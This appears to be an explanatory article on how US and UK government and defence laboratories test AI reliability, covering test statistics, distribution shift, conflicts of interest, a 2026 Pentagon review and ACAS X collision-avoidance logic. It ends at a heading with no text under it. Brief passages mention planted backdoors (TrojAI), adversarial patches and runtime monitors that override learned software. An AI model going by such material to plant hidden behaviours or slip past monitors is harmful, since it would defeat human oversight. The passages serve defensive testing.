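# How government and defence research laboratories test the reliability of AI systems

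## Government laboratories and the meaning of reliability

Government and defence research laboratories do scientific and engineering work for the state and do not depend on product sales for their income. Some belong to a ministry, while universities, non-profit bodies and companies run others under long contracts. Many now build prototypes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, test systems built by others, and advise the officials who must decide whether to use them. Much of that advice concerns reliability, which in engineering means the probability that a system performs correctly for a stated time, or a stated number of uses, under stated conditions. Engineers have long estimated this probability by running a system many times and counting the failures. The method still works for AI systems that learn from data, but within narrower limits than the people who rely on the results may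 expect.

### Who the laboratories are

An in-house military laboratory is part of a defence ministry or an armed service, and its staff are government employees. Examples include the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026), a Pentagon review found almost 90 separate laboratories and centres in the American defence research system. About 25 of those have outside operators, which leaves about 65 in-house.

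A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) does work for a government sponsor, the agency that pays for nearly all of the work and receives its results. A contractor, which can be a university, a non-profit body or a company, employs the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), Marcy Gallo of the Congressional Research Service counts 41 such centres and 12 sponsoring agencies, and puts the centres' federally funded research at over $31 billion in fiscal year 2024. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, and the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA. Most US national laboratories are also FFRDCs. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 centres, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

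A university-affiliated research centre (UARC) is part of a university and maintains technical skills that the Department of Defense does not want to lose. There are 15, and the best known are old. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which the Navy sponsors, dates from 1942. *Strategic Outreach* (Fuller, 2021) explained that the department created the UARC category only in 1996, by policy rather than by statute.

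State AI institutes are newer. They are government offices that study and test advanced AI models, mostly ones built by companies. Examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

Lastly, some agencies pay for research without doing it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its intelligence counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), choose a problem and hire outside teams to work on it. A team paid to build or invent something is called a performer. One DARPA programme, on protecting AI models against deliberate deception, produced a testing platform named Armory. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) lists the outside collaborators as the companies Two Six and IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, and MITRE, a non-profit company that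 runs an FFRDC for the Pentagon.

### What the contracts trade

An FFRDC has far more access than an ordinary contractor, which sees what it needs for the job. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, grants these centres access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government staff, equipment and buildings. In return, a centre must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms, and it may work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot supply the work. The rewritten rules in *FAR Overhaul* keep these terms. An agreement lasts at most five years, but the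 sponsor may renew it after a review, and the relationship can last for decades. One contract for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has run since 1964.

A laboratory that cannot bid against firms is unusually well suited to testing their AI systems. A firm that makes target-recognition software will not willingly show its model and training data to a rival, but it has much less to fear from showing them to such a laboratory.

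UARCs work under similar but looser terms. The Department of Defense (2010) described them in its management plan as centres that receive, on average, more than $6 million a year without competition, for skills that the department has defined as core. Their mission must include education, and Gallo notes that they have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for public and private contracts. The department still expects them to limit their operations to avoid conflicts of interest. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* calls them "trusted advisors and honest brokers".

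Industry has objected to this for decades. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argues that private engineering firms are now as good as the centres and equally free of conflicts. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, partly agreed in 2016. It wrote that for-profit firms could do most of the technical services, but that avoiding conflicts of interest and protecting confidential information often remained sound reasons to use an FFRDC. In AI testing, those reasons probably outweigh the case for using for-profit firms, because the tester has to look inside other people's products.

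Independence from industry does not make a laboratory independent of its sponsor, though. Federal money made up about 98% of FFRDC research spending in every year from 2015 to 2020, according to figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). The sponsor of a Pentagon FFRDC also approves all of its work and reviews it before renewal. A laboratory that finds fault with a project its sponsor favours is therefore reporting to the client that pays its staff. The contract rules require objectivity in that situation but do little to protect it.

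Staff are also scarce, so who tests a system depends partly on who has people available. Congress currently limits the Pentagon's ten FFRDCs to 6,053 staff-years of work for it annually, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that sponsors' requests far exceed that limit. According to DefenseScoop's account of the Pentagon review, the in-house laboratories with special hiring powers lost about 14% of their workforce in the federal cuts that began in 2025.

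With so many bodies involved, it helps to ask who pays for a system, who builds it, who tests it and who decides on its use. One organisation may have several of these roles, and it matters which ones. A team that tests its own system will tend to miss in the test whatever it missed in the design. An office that has paid for a system for years has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Even a fully independent tester can have no effect if it has no part in the decision on use.

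### What a test is supposed to establish

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it does its job. Any claim about reliability must include the conditions. "It works 99% of the time" has no definite meaning unless the tester also states the weather, the operators, the opposition and how long the system ran.

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that the system and the specification itself suit the intended use. For example, if a specification calls for software that finds lorries in daylight photographs, software that does so passes verification. But it fails validation if the unit that receives it works mainly at night, and further testing against the specification would not reveal the problem.

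Military testers make a related distinction between developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, developmental testing helps engineers with the design and checks that the system meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For aircraft, the two have traditionally been separate phases, with developmental testing first. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. It enters service only after passing both.

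The Air Force has used that sequence successfully for about 70 years. The National Academies concluded that it fails for AI, and the reasons are more fundamental than slow bureaucracy.

One reason is that a learned system has no complete specification. Developers can write down exactly what a route planner should do, and the National Academies note that proving its correctness is straightforward. But nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what makes something an image of a lorry. Developers instead collect thousands of labelled examples and let the model find a rule that fits them. The examples stand in for the specification, but they don't specify the right answer for any case they leave out. This leaves very little that a tester can verify in the strict sense. A tester can check the success rate on a set of images, but that rate depends on which images someone chose to include.

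Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. New terrain, a new camera or repainted enemy vehicles can cause it. The National Academies consider it certain that a deployed model will encounter conditions absent from its training data and behave unexpectedly. Elliott, then head of test and evaluation at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system may operate, and that results from that fraction are hard to generalise. Physics helps testers predict how an aircraft wing will behave between test points. A wing that holds at two loads will normally hold at a load in between. But a neural network that recognises a vehicle from two angles may miss it from an angle in between, and testers have no comparable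 theory for predicting when this will happen.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on the new data, but retraining changes the model's behaviour. The new version may do better in the desert and worse in the forest, so testers have to try it again under the old conditions as well as the new ones. The National Academies therefore want testing to continue for as long as the system is in service. They add that units in the field often lack the data connections that commercial methods of continuous retraining rely on.

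### The arithmetic of testing without failures

Even if a laboratory has a fixed model and a fair sample of the conditions of use, it still has to work out how many tests it needs.

Let each trial succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is pⁿ. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, a run of n clean trials would have probability 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that a system this poor, or poorer, would produce it at most 5% of the time. Setting 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives

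n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. Statisticians then claim, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 99%. (The 95% describes the procedure. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough.) A single failure among the trials raises the requirement to 473. A target of 95% needs only 59 clean trials, and a target of 99.9% needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials is three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out.

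These numbers are manageable for an image classifier, and a proven success rate of 99% would be very welcome for many military uses of AI. A system that runs continuously and kills people when it fails needs a much lower failure rate. If that rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs T = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one unit, or more than three centuries on a thousand units in parallel.

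In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the general case against such tests. They considered a failure probability of the kind required of flight-control systems, 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A test that ends at the first failure would last, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

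Much of the paper deals with possible ways around this result. Developers might, for instance, fix each bug as it appears, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. Even if the trend held perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

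Separate teams might instead write three versions of the program, with a majority vote deciding the output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem, so the failures may not be independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together so much more often than independence predicts that the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Showing that another set of versions does fail independently, at the rates that matter, would take as long as the test that voting was meant to avoid.

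Butler and Finelli note an exception. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, so it may be feasible for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second for each test, their target would need about 1.3 years of testing. The exception does not help with flight control, which takes ten or more inputs a second. It does suggest that people disagree about whether software reliability can be measured partly because they have different kinds of software in mind. Rob Ashmore of Dstl argued that such measurement is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, while conceding that it is unlikely to be practical in every case (Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*). Bev Littlewood of City University in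 London had reached a compatible view, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest" (Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional programs, but their calculation of test time applies equally to a neural network because it does not depend on a human having written the code.

### What independence assumes

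The figure of 299 is more encouraging, but it is also more misleading for AI because it depends on simple assumptions that are easily violated.

Trials are independent if, once the success rate is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. If a laboratory tests a model on 300 video frames from ten flights, frames from the same flight share the light, the terrain and the camera, so a model that recognises a vehicle in one frame will very likely recognise it in the next. In the extreme case, where all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the laboratory effectively has ten trials, not 300. Ten trials without a failure support a claim of only at least 74% success at 95% confidence. Simulation can hide the same weakness, because even a million runs of one simulator share its errors.

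The calculation also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of conditions as the intended use, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. A detector might find vehicles in 99% of clear images but 50% of foggy ones. Testers who work in clear weather would report 99%. If one image in ten is foggy in service, the true figure there is about 94%, and more clear-weather trials would only increase the testers' confidence in the wrong figure.

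The formula also requires p, the probability of failure per input, to stay constant. Butler and Finelli assumed that it would and remarked that a changing probability would require even more testing. Retraining the model changes p all at once. The 299 clean trials were run on the old version, and how much they reveal about the new one is a matter of judgement that the formula cannot settle.

Testers never have enough time to test for rare, catastrophic failures. They do have time to test for ordinary failures, but the results hold only for the conditions they sampled and the version they ran. Most AI systems in defence today face this second limitation long before the first. In both cases, a decision to use the system has to rest on something besides a count of successes.

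### Evidence beside the count

Butler's answer to rare failures was formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a design satisfies its specification. A NASA web page he curated concludes that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use them. Formal methods need a specification, so they suit some AI systems better than others. They have gone furthest with ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A computer works out the rules in advance, so analysts can check them before any aircraft carries them. Where engineers can prove little about a learned component, they can put a simpler system around it. The X-62A, a test jet that machine-learned software has flown, relies on runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches the software and takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. At JPL, engineers rehearse an AI-planned drive on a simulated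 rover before sending the plan to Mars.

Other kinds of evidence make the count more believable. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, which looks for hidden behaviours planted in AI models, testers score research teams on data the teams never see. JATIC, a Pentagon project, gives different test teams the same software so that their measurements are comparable. Government AI institutes have specialists attack commercial models, because a determined adversary chooses inputs deliberately, and a success rate over random inputs is a poor guide to what such an adversary will find.

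None of these produces a reliability figure that an official could simply compare with a threshold. Dstl and several US programmes therefore use assurance cases, structured written arguments that connect each piece of evidence to a claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case does not reduce the uncertainty, but the people who write it must state their assumptions, including those behind the 299 trials.

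## How APL, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute arrange the work

Most of the laboratories that gather this kind of evidence also do other work. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) builds AI systems, advises the officials who buy them and tests what other teams have built. It is a division of Johns Hopkins University and, according to APL's *University Collaborations*, the largest university-affiliated research centre in the United States. Two federally funded research and development centres, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), work on the same problems but are organised differently.

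### APL's Intelligent Systems Center

APL does much of its AI work in the Intelligent Systems Center. The laboratory describes the Center as its focal point for research in AI, robotics and neuroscience (Johns Hopkins APL, *Intelligent Systems Center*). The Center also manages APL's AI strategy. Its researchers build robots that work alongside people, adapt generative models to military needs and design interfaces to the nervous system. Their equipment includes a motion-capture room, a computing cluster for generative models and a mobile laboratory for field trials.

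Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence* calls evaluation a core mission of the Center and describes the evaluation of new AI technologies as "itself a research topic". That description is fair, at least for systems that keep learning after delivery, because an ordinary test score describes such a system only on the day of the test. A tester also needs to know whether the system forgets old tasks as it learns new ones, and whether earlier learning helps it with later tasks. To find out, the tester has to run it through long sequences of tasks while keeping everything else the same. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Center developed a test environment, L2Explorer, on which its researchers evaluate agents for lifelong learning. APL regularly publishes datasets, benchmarks and evaluation tools, so outsiders can examine some of its methods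 even when they cannot see the system under test.

APL calls itself a trusted technical adviser to the government, and this role leads it to test other people's systems. When DARPA or IARPA pays several teams to work on the same problem, the agency needs someone to compare the results. The tester should not be a competitor, but has to understand the teams' methods well enough to set a fair test. APL led the testing for IARPA's MICrONS, a programme that studied brain circuits in order to improve machine learning. It was also a core member of the DARPA team behind the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a contest between eight AI research teams, and it helps to test the detectors that funded teams build in TrojAI. To do this well, APL has to employ people who could have built the systems themselves, and who do build such systems on other projects.

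### The Institute for Assured Autonomy

Sponsors will pay to test a system they plan to field, but they have less reason to pay for research into testing in general. Johns Hopkins University has funded some of that research itself. In 2020 it committed $30 million to the Institute for Assured Autonomy, which APL runs jointly with the university's Whiting School of Engineering. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes the money as an internal investment from the university president's office. *Johns Hopkins researchers advance AI and autonomous machines* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2021) reports that the Institute called for proposals from across the university and began with ten projects. A researcher from APL and one from the university jointly led nearly all of them.

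In one project on retraining, Marin Kobilarov of the Whiting School and Paul Stankiewicz of APL set out to compare successive versions of autonomous software so that developers could catch failures that an update introduces. Another project put monitors around learning algorithms that control city infrastructure, a form of runtime assurance. A third tried to make object recognition withstand physical tricks, such as sticking a patch on an object or partly hiding it. The Institute also funded work on policy for autonomous vehicles, with researchers from the university's school of public health.

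LaPointe and colleagues list the projects and promise demonstrations in autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care, but they give no measurements of how well any of the methods work. They acknowledge that the boundary between where learned algorithms work well and where they fail is unclear. In 2024 the Institute led APL and the Whiting School's participation in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a Department of Commerce initiative that brought companies, universities and agencies together to work on safety standards.

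### From an Army requirement to a prototype

Work for a sponsor follows a more formal route. A government office with a need and a budget brings a task to the laboratory, whose primary sponsor must also approve it. According to the Pentagon's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, this approval is required for all of a centre's work. UARCs need the same approval as FFRDCs, and APL's primary sponsor is the Navy.

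After a project is approved, the customer's engineers can work with APL while the design can still change. A current project on clearing unexploded ordnance is an example. APL is developing a prototype for autonomous clearance that draws on the requirements of the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, the Army's programme for remotely operated ground robots. This is a programme of record, meaning that it has approved requirements and its own place in the defence budget. The Navy is also interested because its expeditionary forces face similar explosive hazards. Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reported in June that Tim Pietrzyk, an electrical engineer representing the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, had spent several days in the Intelligent Systems Center with the APL team, integrating and refining the robot's onboard computers.

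Development and field experiments are continuing. The team uses data and comments from operators to refine the robot and to plan the prototype's transition to a programme that can buy and maintain it. APL does not sell products, so a company would presumably have to manufacture any version that soldiers use widely.

The Army and Navy are the project's customers, APL builds the prototype, and the Army would decide whether to adopt it for its own programme. The testing so far is developmental, as is normal at this stage, and the builders use the results to improve their design. But the project team says that its choice of mature technology speeds up delivery "without compromising reliability or safety", and field experiments by the same team are weak support for that claim. Confirming it would require operational testing by people who did not build the robot.

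When APL is the tester in a programme such as MICrONS, it gives the agency measurements and a judgement about other teams' work.

### Tools at Lincoln Laboratory

MIT Lincoln Laboratory treats reliability mainly as a problem of building tools. Its project AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies (ASERT) develops software and techniques that engineers can use to improve, evaluate and monitor AI systems. The project starts from two known weaknesses of neural networks, described in the laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies*: they break down when someone tries to trick them, and when inputs are noisy or unlike the training data.

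Part of the work concerns the confidence scores that models attach to their answers. Users need these scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. Suppose a model marks 1,000 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged, each with 90% confidence, but only 700 of them are. A model that made the same mistakes but reported 70% confidence would be more useful to a relief team, because the team would know to check. ASERT uses methods of estimating uncertainty to make the scores more dependable, and the models it studies include some that assess damage to buildings from overhead images. Distribution shift can still make calibrated scores unreliable, because engineers measure calibration on a particular set of data. Scores that were accurate for one city after a flood may be badly wrong for another after an earthquake.

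ASERT also combines classifiers, detectors and human analysts, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If a detector misses 10% of targets, an analyst misses 20%, and the misses are independent, together they miss only 2%. But fog makes an image difficult for both. If the analyst also misses every target the detector misses, the pair misses 10% and the analyst adds nothing. Knight and Leveson found the same kind of overlap between programs written by people working separately. A laboratory therefore has to test the combination, because it can't calculate the result from tests of the parts.

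ASERT collaborates on an open-source toolbox with a project of the USAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a joint programme of the US Air Force and MIT. The toolbox lets researchers configure an experiment and repeat it exactly. Publishing tools makes it less awkward for Lincoln to both build and judge systems, because other people can run the tests and draw their own conclusions. However, an error in a widely used tool affects the results of everyone who uses it.

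### Trust and incidents at the Software Engineering Institute

In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). It studies how much people rely on AI systems and whether that reliance is justified.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A detector might be right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% at night. An operator who accepts all its alerts trusts it too much at night, while one who switches it off after a bad night gets no benefit from it the next morning. A test of the software alone would give the same results for both operators, so testers have to measure the detector's accuracy and the operator's behaviour under the same conditions and compare them.

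Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD center to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems* reports that no established standards exist for testing and measuring calibrated trust, so CaTE has to develop the measurements before anyone can use them to approve a system. CaTE has published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models. According to a research log, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook covers the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operators. SEI researchers discussed in a podcast (2023) what an organisation should ask before it adopts an AI system.

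The SEI also works on AI systems after they are in use. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which analyses attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and works with the people who can fix them. The team extends the institute's similar work on ordinary software, which its CERT Coordination Center has done since 1988. Incident reports reveal kinds of failure that testers had not thought to check for, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported.

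### Building, advising and testing under one roof

An obvious weakness of the APL arrangement is that engineers could favour their own approach when they evaluate other people's work. If the Army asked APL to compare several companies' software for clearing explosives, APL's engineers would know the task unusually well, but they would also have spent months or years on their own solution.

Specialists in government contracts worry that a contractor may see and exploit its rivals' secrets, write requirements that favour its own design, or have to judge its own work. The ban on competing with industry deals fairly well with the first two problems, because a laboratory that cannot sell robots has little to gain commercially from either. It does much less about a laboratory judging its own work, because engineers can be attached to a design even if they would not profit from its sale, and a favourable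 result may bring in the next year's funding.

On paper, the limits that UARCs accept on their operations also cover conflicts of interest in testing, and *University Collaborations* says that such centres work "free from conflicts of interest or competition with commercial industry". Whether a particular test lives up to that promise depends on what else the laboratory has built, and for whom. Avoiding conflicts therefore depends largely on the primary sponsor, which can refuse to approve a task that would have a laboratory assess its own prototype. The sponsor may not want to refuse, though, if it needs an answer quickly and the builders know the system best.

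Work with companies can also create conflicts of interest. Johns Hopkins APL and Microsoft recently demonstrated an AI agent that uses large language models to coordinate teams of different robots. The partnership, which combines APL's autonomy software with Microsoft's cloud tools, is not improper. But if the Pentagon later asked APL to compare Microsoft's products with a competitor's, the competitor would have reason to object.

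Most published criticism of the laboratories, however, is about competition and cost, and little of it is about biased tests. In March 2026 the Ronald Reagan Institute, a policy organisation, recommended that the Pentagon audit its laboratories to make sure they were not developing technology that it could buy ready-made or that start-ups could produce. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the recommendation, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that some of the laboratories' work might duplicate or even compete with industry's, but accepted that private investors would probably not fund a 20-year research project. Gallo lists related concerns raised by members of Congress, including contracts awarded without competition and "mission creep", the gradual spread of FFRDCs into new activities.

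The GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined how the Pentagon justifies giving FFRDCs contracts without competition and how it checks their performance. Sponsors must review each centre at least once every five years and consider alternative sources when they do. They also collect performance information every year, but the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees the system, was not assured of seeing it each year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Without that information, the office would find it hard to tell good advice from advice that sponsors merely liked. The GAO recommended that sponsors report the information to the office annually, and the Pentagon agreed.

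Defenders of the centres reply that outsiders could not do the work. Mark Peters, the head of MITRE, argues that FFRDCs can test technology in realistic conditions and supply independent evidence, according to Edwards (2026), in *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*. Peters has an interest in saying so, since MITRE operates FFRDCs, but outsiders do face practical obstacles. A Johns Hopkins APL advertisement for a specialist in AI assurance requires US citizenship and an active Secret clearance, with eligibility for Top Secret. An academic without a clearance could not examine a classified system or the data behind it, however good their methods. Some of the equipment is also hard to find elsewhere. Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, described to DefenseScoop an Army chamber that was running at −20°F and can go down to −40°F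 or −50°F, which is more extreme than anything the private sector typically has.

The reply is a convincing argument for testing inside the government's own circle of laboratories, but not for having the laboratory that built a system test it. The Pentagon has many laboratories with cleared staff and could ask one to test what another has built. The second team would need time to learn the system, which is hard to spare when staff are so scarce. A separate team may not be worthwhile for a cheap, early prototype, but it probably is for a system close to being fielded, because users will soon be exposed to any faults the builders missed.

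### What the Pentagon's review found

Whether the laboratories can spare a second team depends on their condition. The Pentagon examined this in its Defense Research Enterprise Review, published in June 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the study in January, and Jewell led it. In 90 days, the reviewers collected more than 200 submissions and visited 30 sites, about a third of the total. They called the system "fundamentally sound" but described serious problems with its buildings, staff and administration.

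The average laboratory building is more than 45 years old. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026), some laboratories, especially those on military bases, may lack the network capacity to share large datasets or enough stable electricity to run AI. These limits matter more for learned systems than for most equipment because each retrained model must be tested again. A laboratory without the power to run those tests will have to skip some or send the work elsewhere.

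The armed services often divert construction money from laboratories to more urgent needs, such as repairs to barracks. The review therefore asks Congress for a protected fund of just under $5 billion over five years. It also proposes raising the cost limit for small construction projects, which need less paperwork, from $9 million to $20 million. Aerospace America notes that the reviewers found excess capacity at some facilities and suggested more commercial use of them, which might also give outside testers access.

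Security clearance backlogs and slow hiring are worsening the staff shortage. Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026) reports that the hiring process discourages younger skilled people, and that the review recommends using AI to speed up clearances. The clearance requirement that keeps outside evaluators away therefore also delays the laboratories' own recruits. The review called much of the recent 14% loss of staff "indiscriminate", because laboratory directors had not chosen who left. If a laboratory loses the only two people able to design a test for a learning system, the headcount understates the loss. The remaining staff have been working long hours to get systems into the field, which leaves them less time to check each other's work.

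Laboratories may also label similar work differently, with one reporting a project as "Human-Machine Teaming" and another as "AI Agent Development". The Pentagon also lacks a complete list of its specialised facilities. An official who wants an independent team to test a new AI agent may therefore struggle to find out who has tested something similar. The review recommends a searchable database of facilities. It does not recommend closing or merging institutions, and concludes that "most overlap is driven by mission need". Some overlap is also useful for testing, because checking one laboratory's results independently requires another laboratory with the same skills.

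### Measuring laboratories by outcomes

In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would begin judging in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs by what their work achieves. The existing measures are mostly counts of activity and rates of spending. These help with financial control, but a laboratory can spend its budget on time and produce many reports that nobody uses. Under the new plan, which carries out the last of the review's 14 recommendations, the department will develop separate measures for different kinds of institution. Auditors should be able to check these measures, which should also track progress over the long periods research takes. The announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, says a small pilot will come first.

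The plan would answer part of the GAO's complaint, and it takes into account that crude measures distort behaviour. The hard part will be defining a good outcome for a laboratory that tests, because a test team may do its best work by showing that a robot is not ready. The visible outcome is then a delay, rather than the robot in service that a development team can point to. If the department counts systems fielded, it will reward testers for approving them. It could instead check, some years later, whether a laboratory's predictions about a system matched what happened in use. This would suit testers much better, but the armed services would have to keep records of how AI systems perform after delivery and share them with the laboratories.

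## ACAS X: checking computed collision-avoidance rules for aircraft

Civil aviation already keeps records of how a safety system performs after delivery. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Ground stations record these alerts, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory analyses them for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The records show that TCAS works as designed but also alerts many pilots who are in no danger. Lincoln could also use the many real encounters in these records to test a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

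MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions of the new system for airliners, large and small unmanned aircraft, and helicopters. The FAA leads and funds the programme and decides on certification. Johns Hopkins APL's *ACAS X* names the FAA, Lincoln, MITRE and APL among the developers. Lincoln and APL have also done much of the testing, so developers and testers overlap here too. But the testers could define failure exactly, an advantage that is rare in AI. Failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

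### From hand-written rules to a computed table

Lincoln Laboratory has worked on air traffic control for the FAA since the early 1970s, when it turned its Radar Division into an Air Traffic Control Division (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2022). Work on an onboard warning system became urgent after a collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978. Another collision killed 82 over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and Congress then made the warning system, known as TCAS, compulsory.

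TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it calculates how much separation a standard climb and a standard descent would give, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate that gives enough. Engineers added many more rules to handle sensor noise, differences in how pilots respond, and encounters with several aircraft at once.

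Real pilots do not always behave as those rules assume. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that situation, but each patch makes the rules more complicated. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the TCAS logic as difficult to modify. TCAS also alerts too often, and in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures that carry no risk of collision.

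*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) described a different approach, in which engineers specify the probabilities of different aircraft and pilot behaviours and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation. The framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, the positions and speeds of the two aircraft), the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and the costs. A near collision has a very high cost, while issuing an alert or reversing an earlier one has a small cost.

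Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. The system should then alert only if doing so lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.01. If that probability is 0.03 without an alert and 0.005 with one, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.03 and alerting has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so the system should alert. If the probabilities are 0.008 and 0.002, the expected cost is 0.008 for staying silent and 0.012 for alerting, so the system should stay silent, even though an alert would make a collision less likely.

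The real problem has many steps, because the system can also wait and decide a second later. Suppose that in the first case the aircraft have a 60% chance of drifting apart during that second, which would leave a collision probability of 0.001 and no need for an alert. Otherwise the system alerts late, at a cost of 0.01, and the collision probability is 0.008, for a total cost of 0.018. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.0078, about half the cost of alerting at once.

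Dynamic programming does this calculation for every state. It begins at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The computer never has to list the possible flight paths, of which there are more than there are particles in the universe. A model with up to 10 million states takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and yields a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state of the encounter once a second, allows for its uncertainty, and looks up the best action.

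Some of the computed advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, an early alert may send the pilot the wrong way, so it can be best to wait briefly and see which one ends up higher, a delay that TCAS does not have.

Analysts can inspect the entries of the finished table one by one, and engineers can update the system by replacing the table without changing the code. But the table is optimal only for the model and penalties that the engineers chose. If they leave a situation out of the model, the computer will optimize the table for a slightly different problem from the real one.

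### Evidence from simulated encounters

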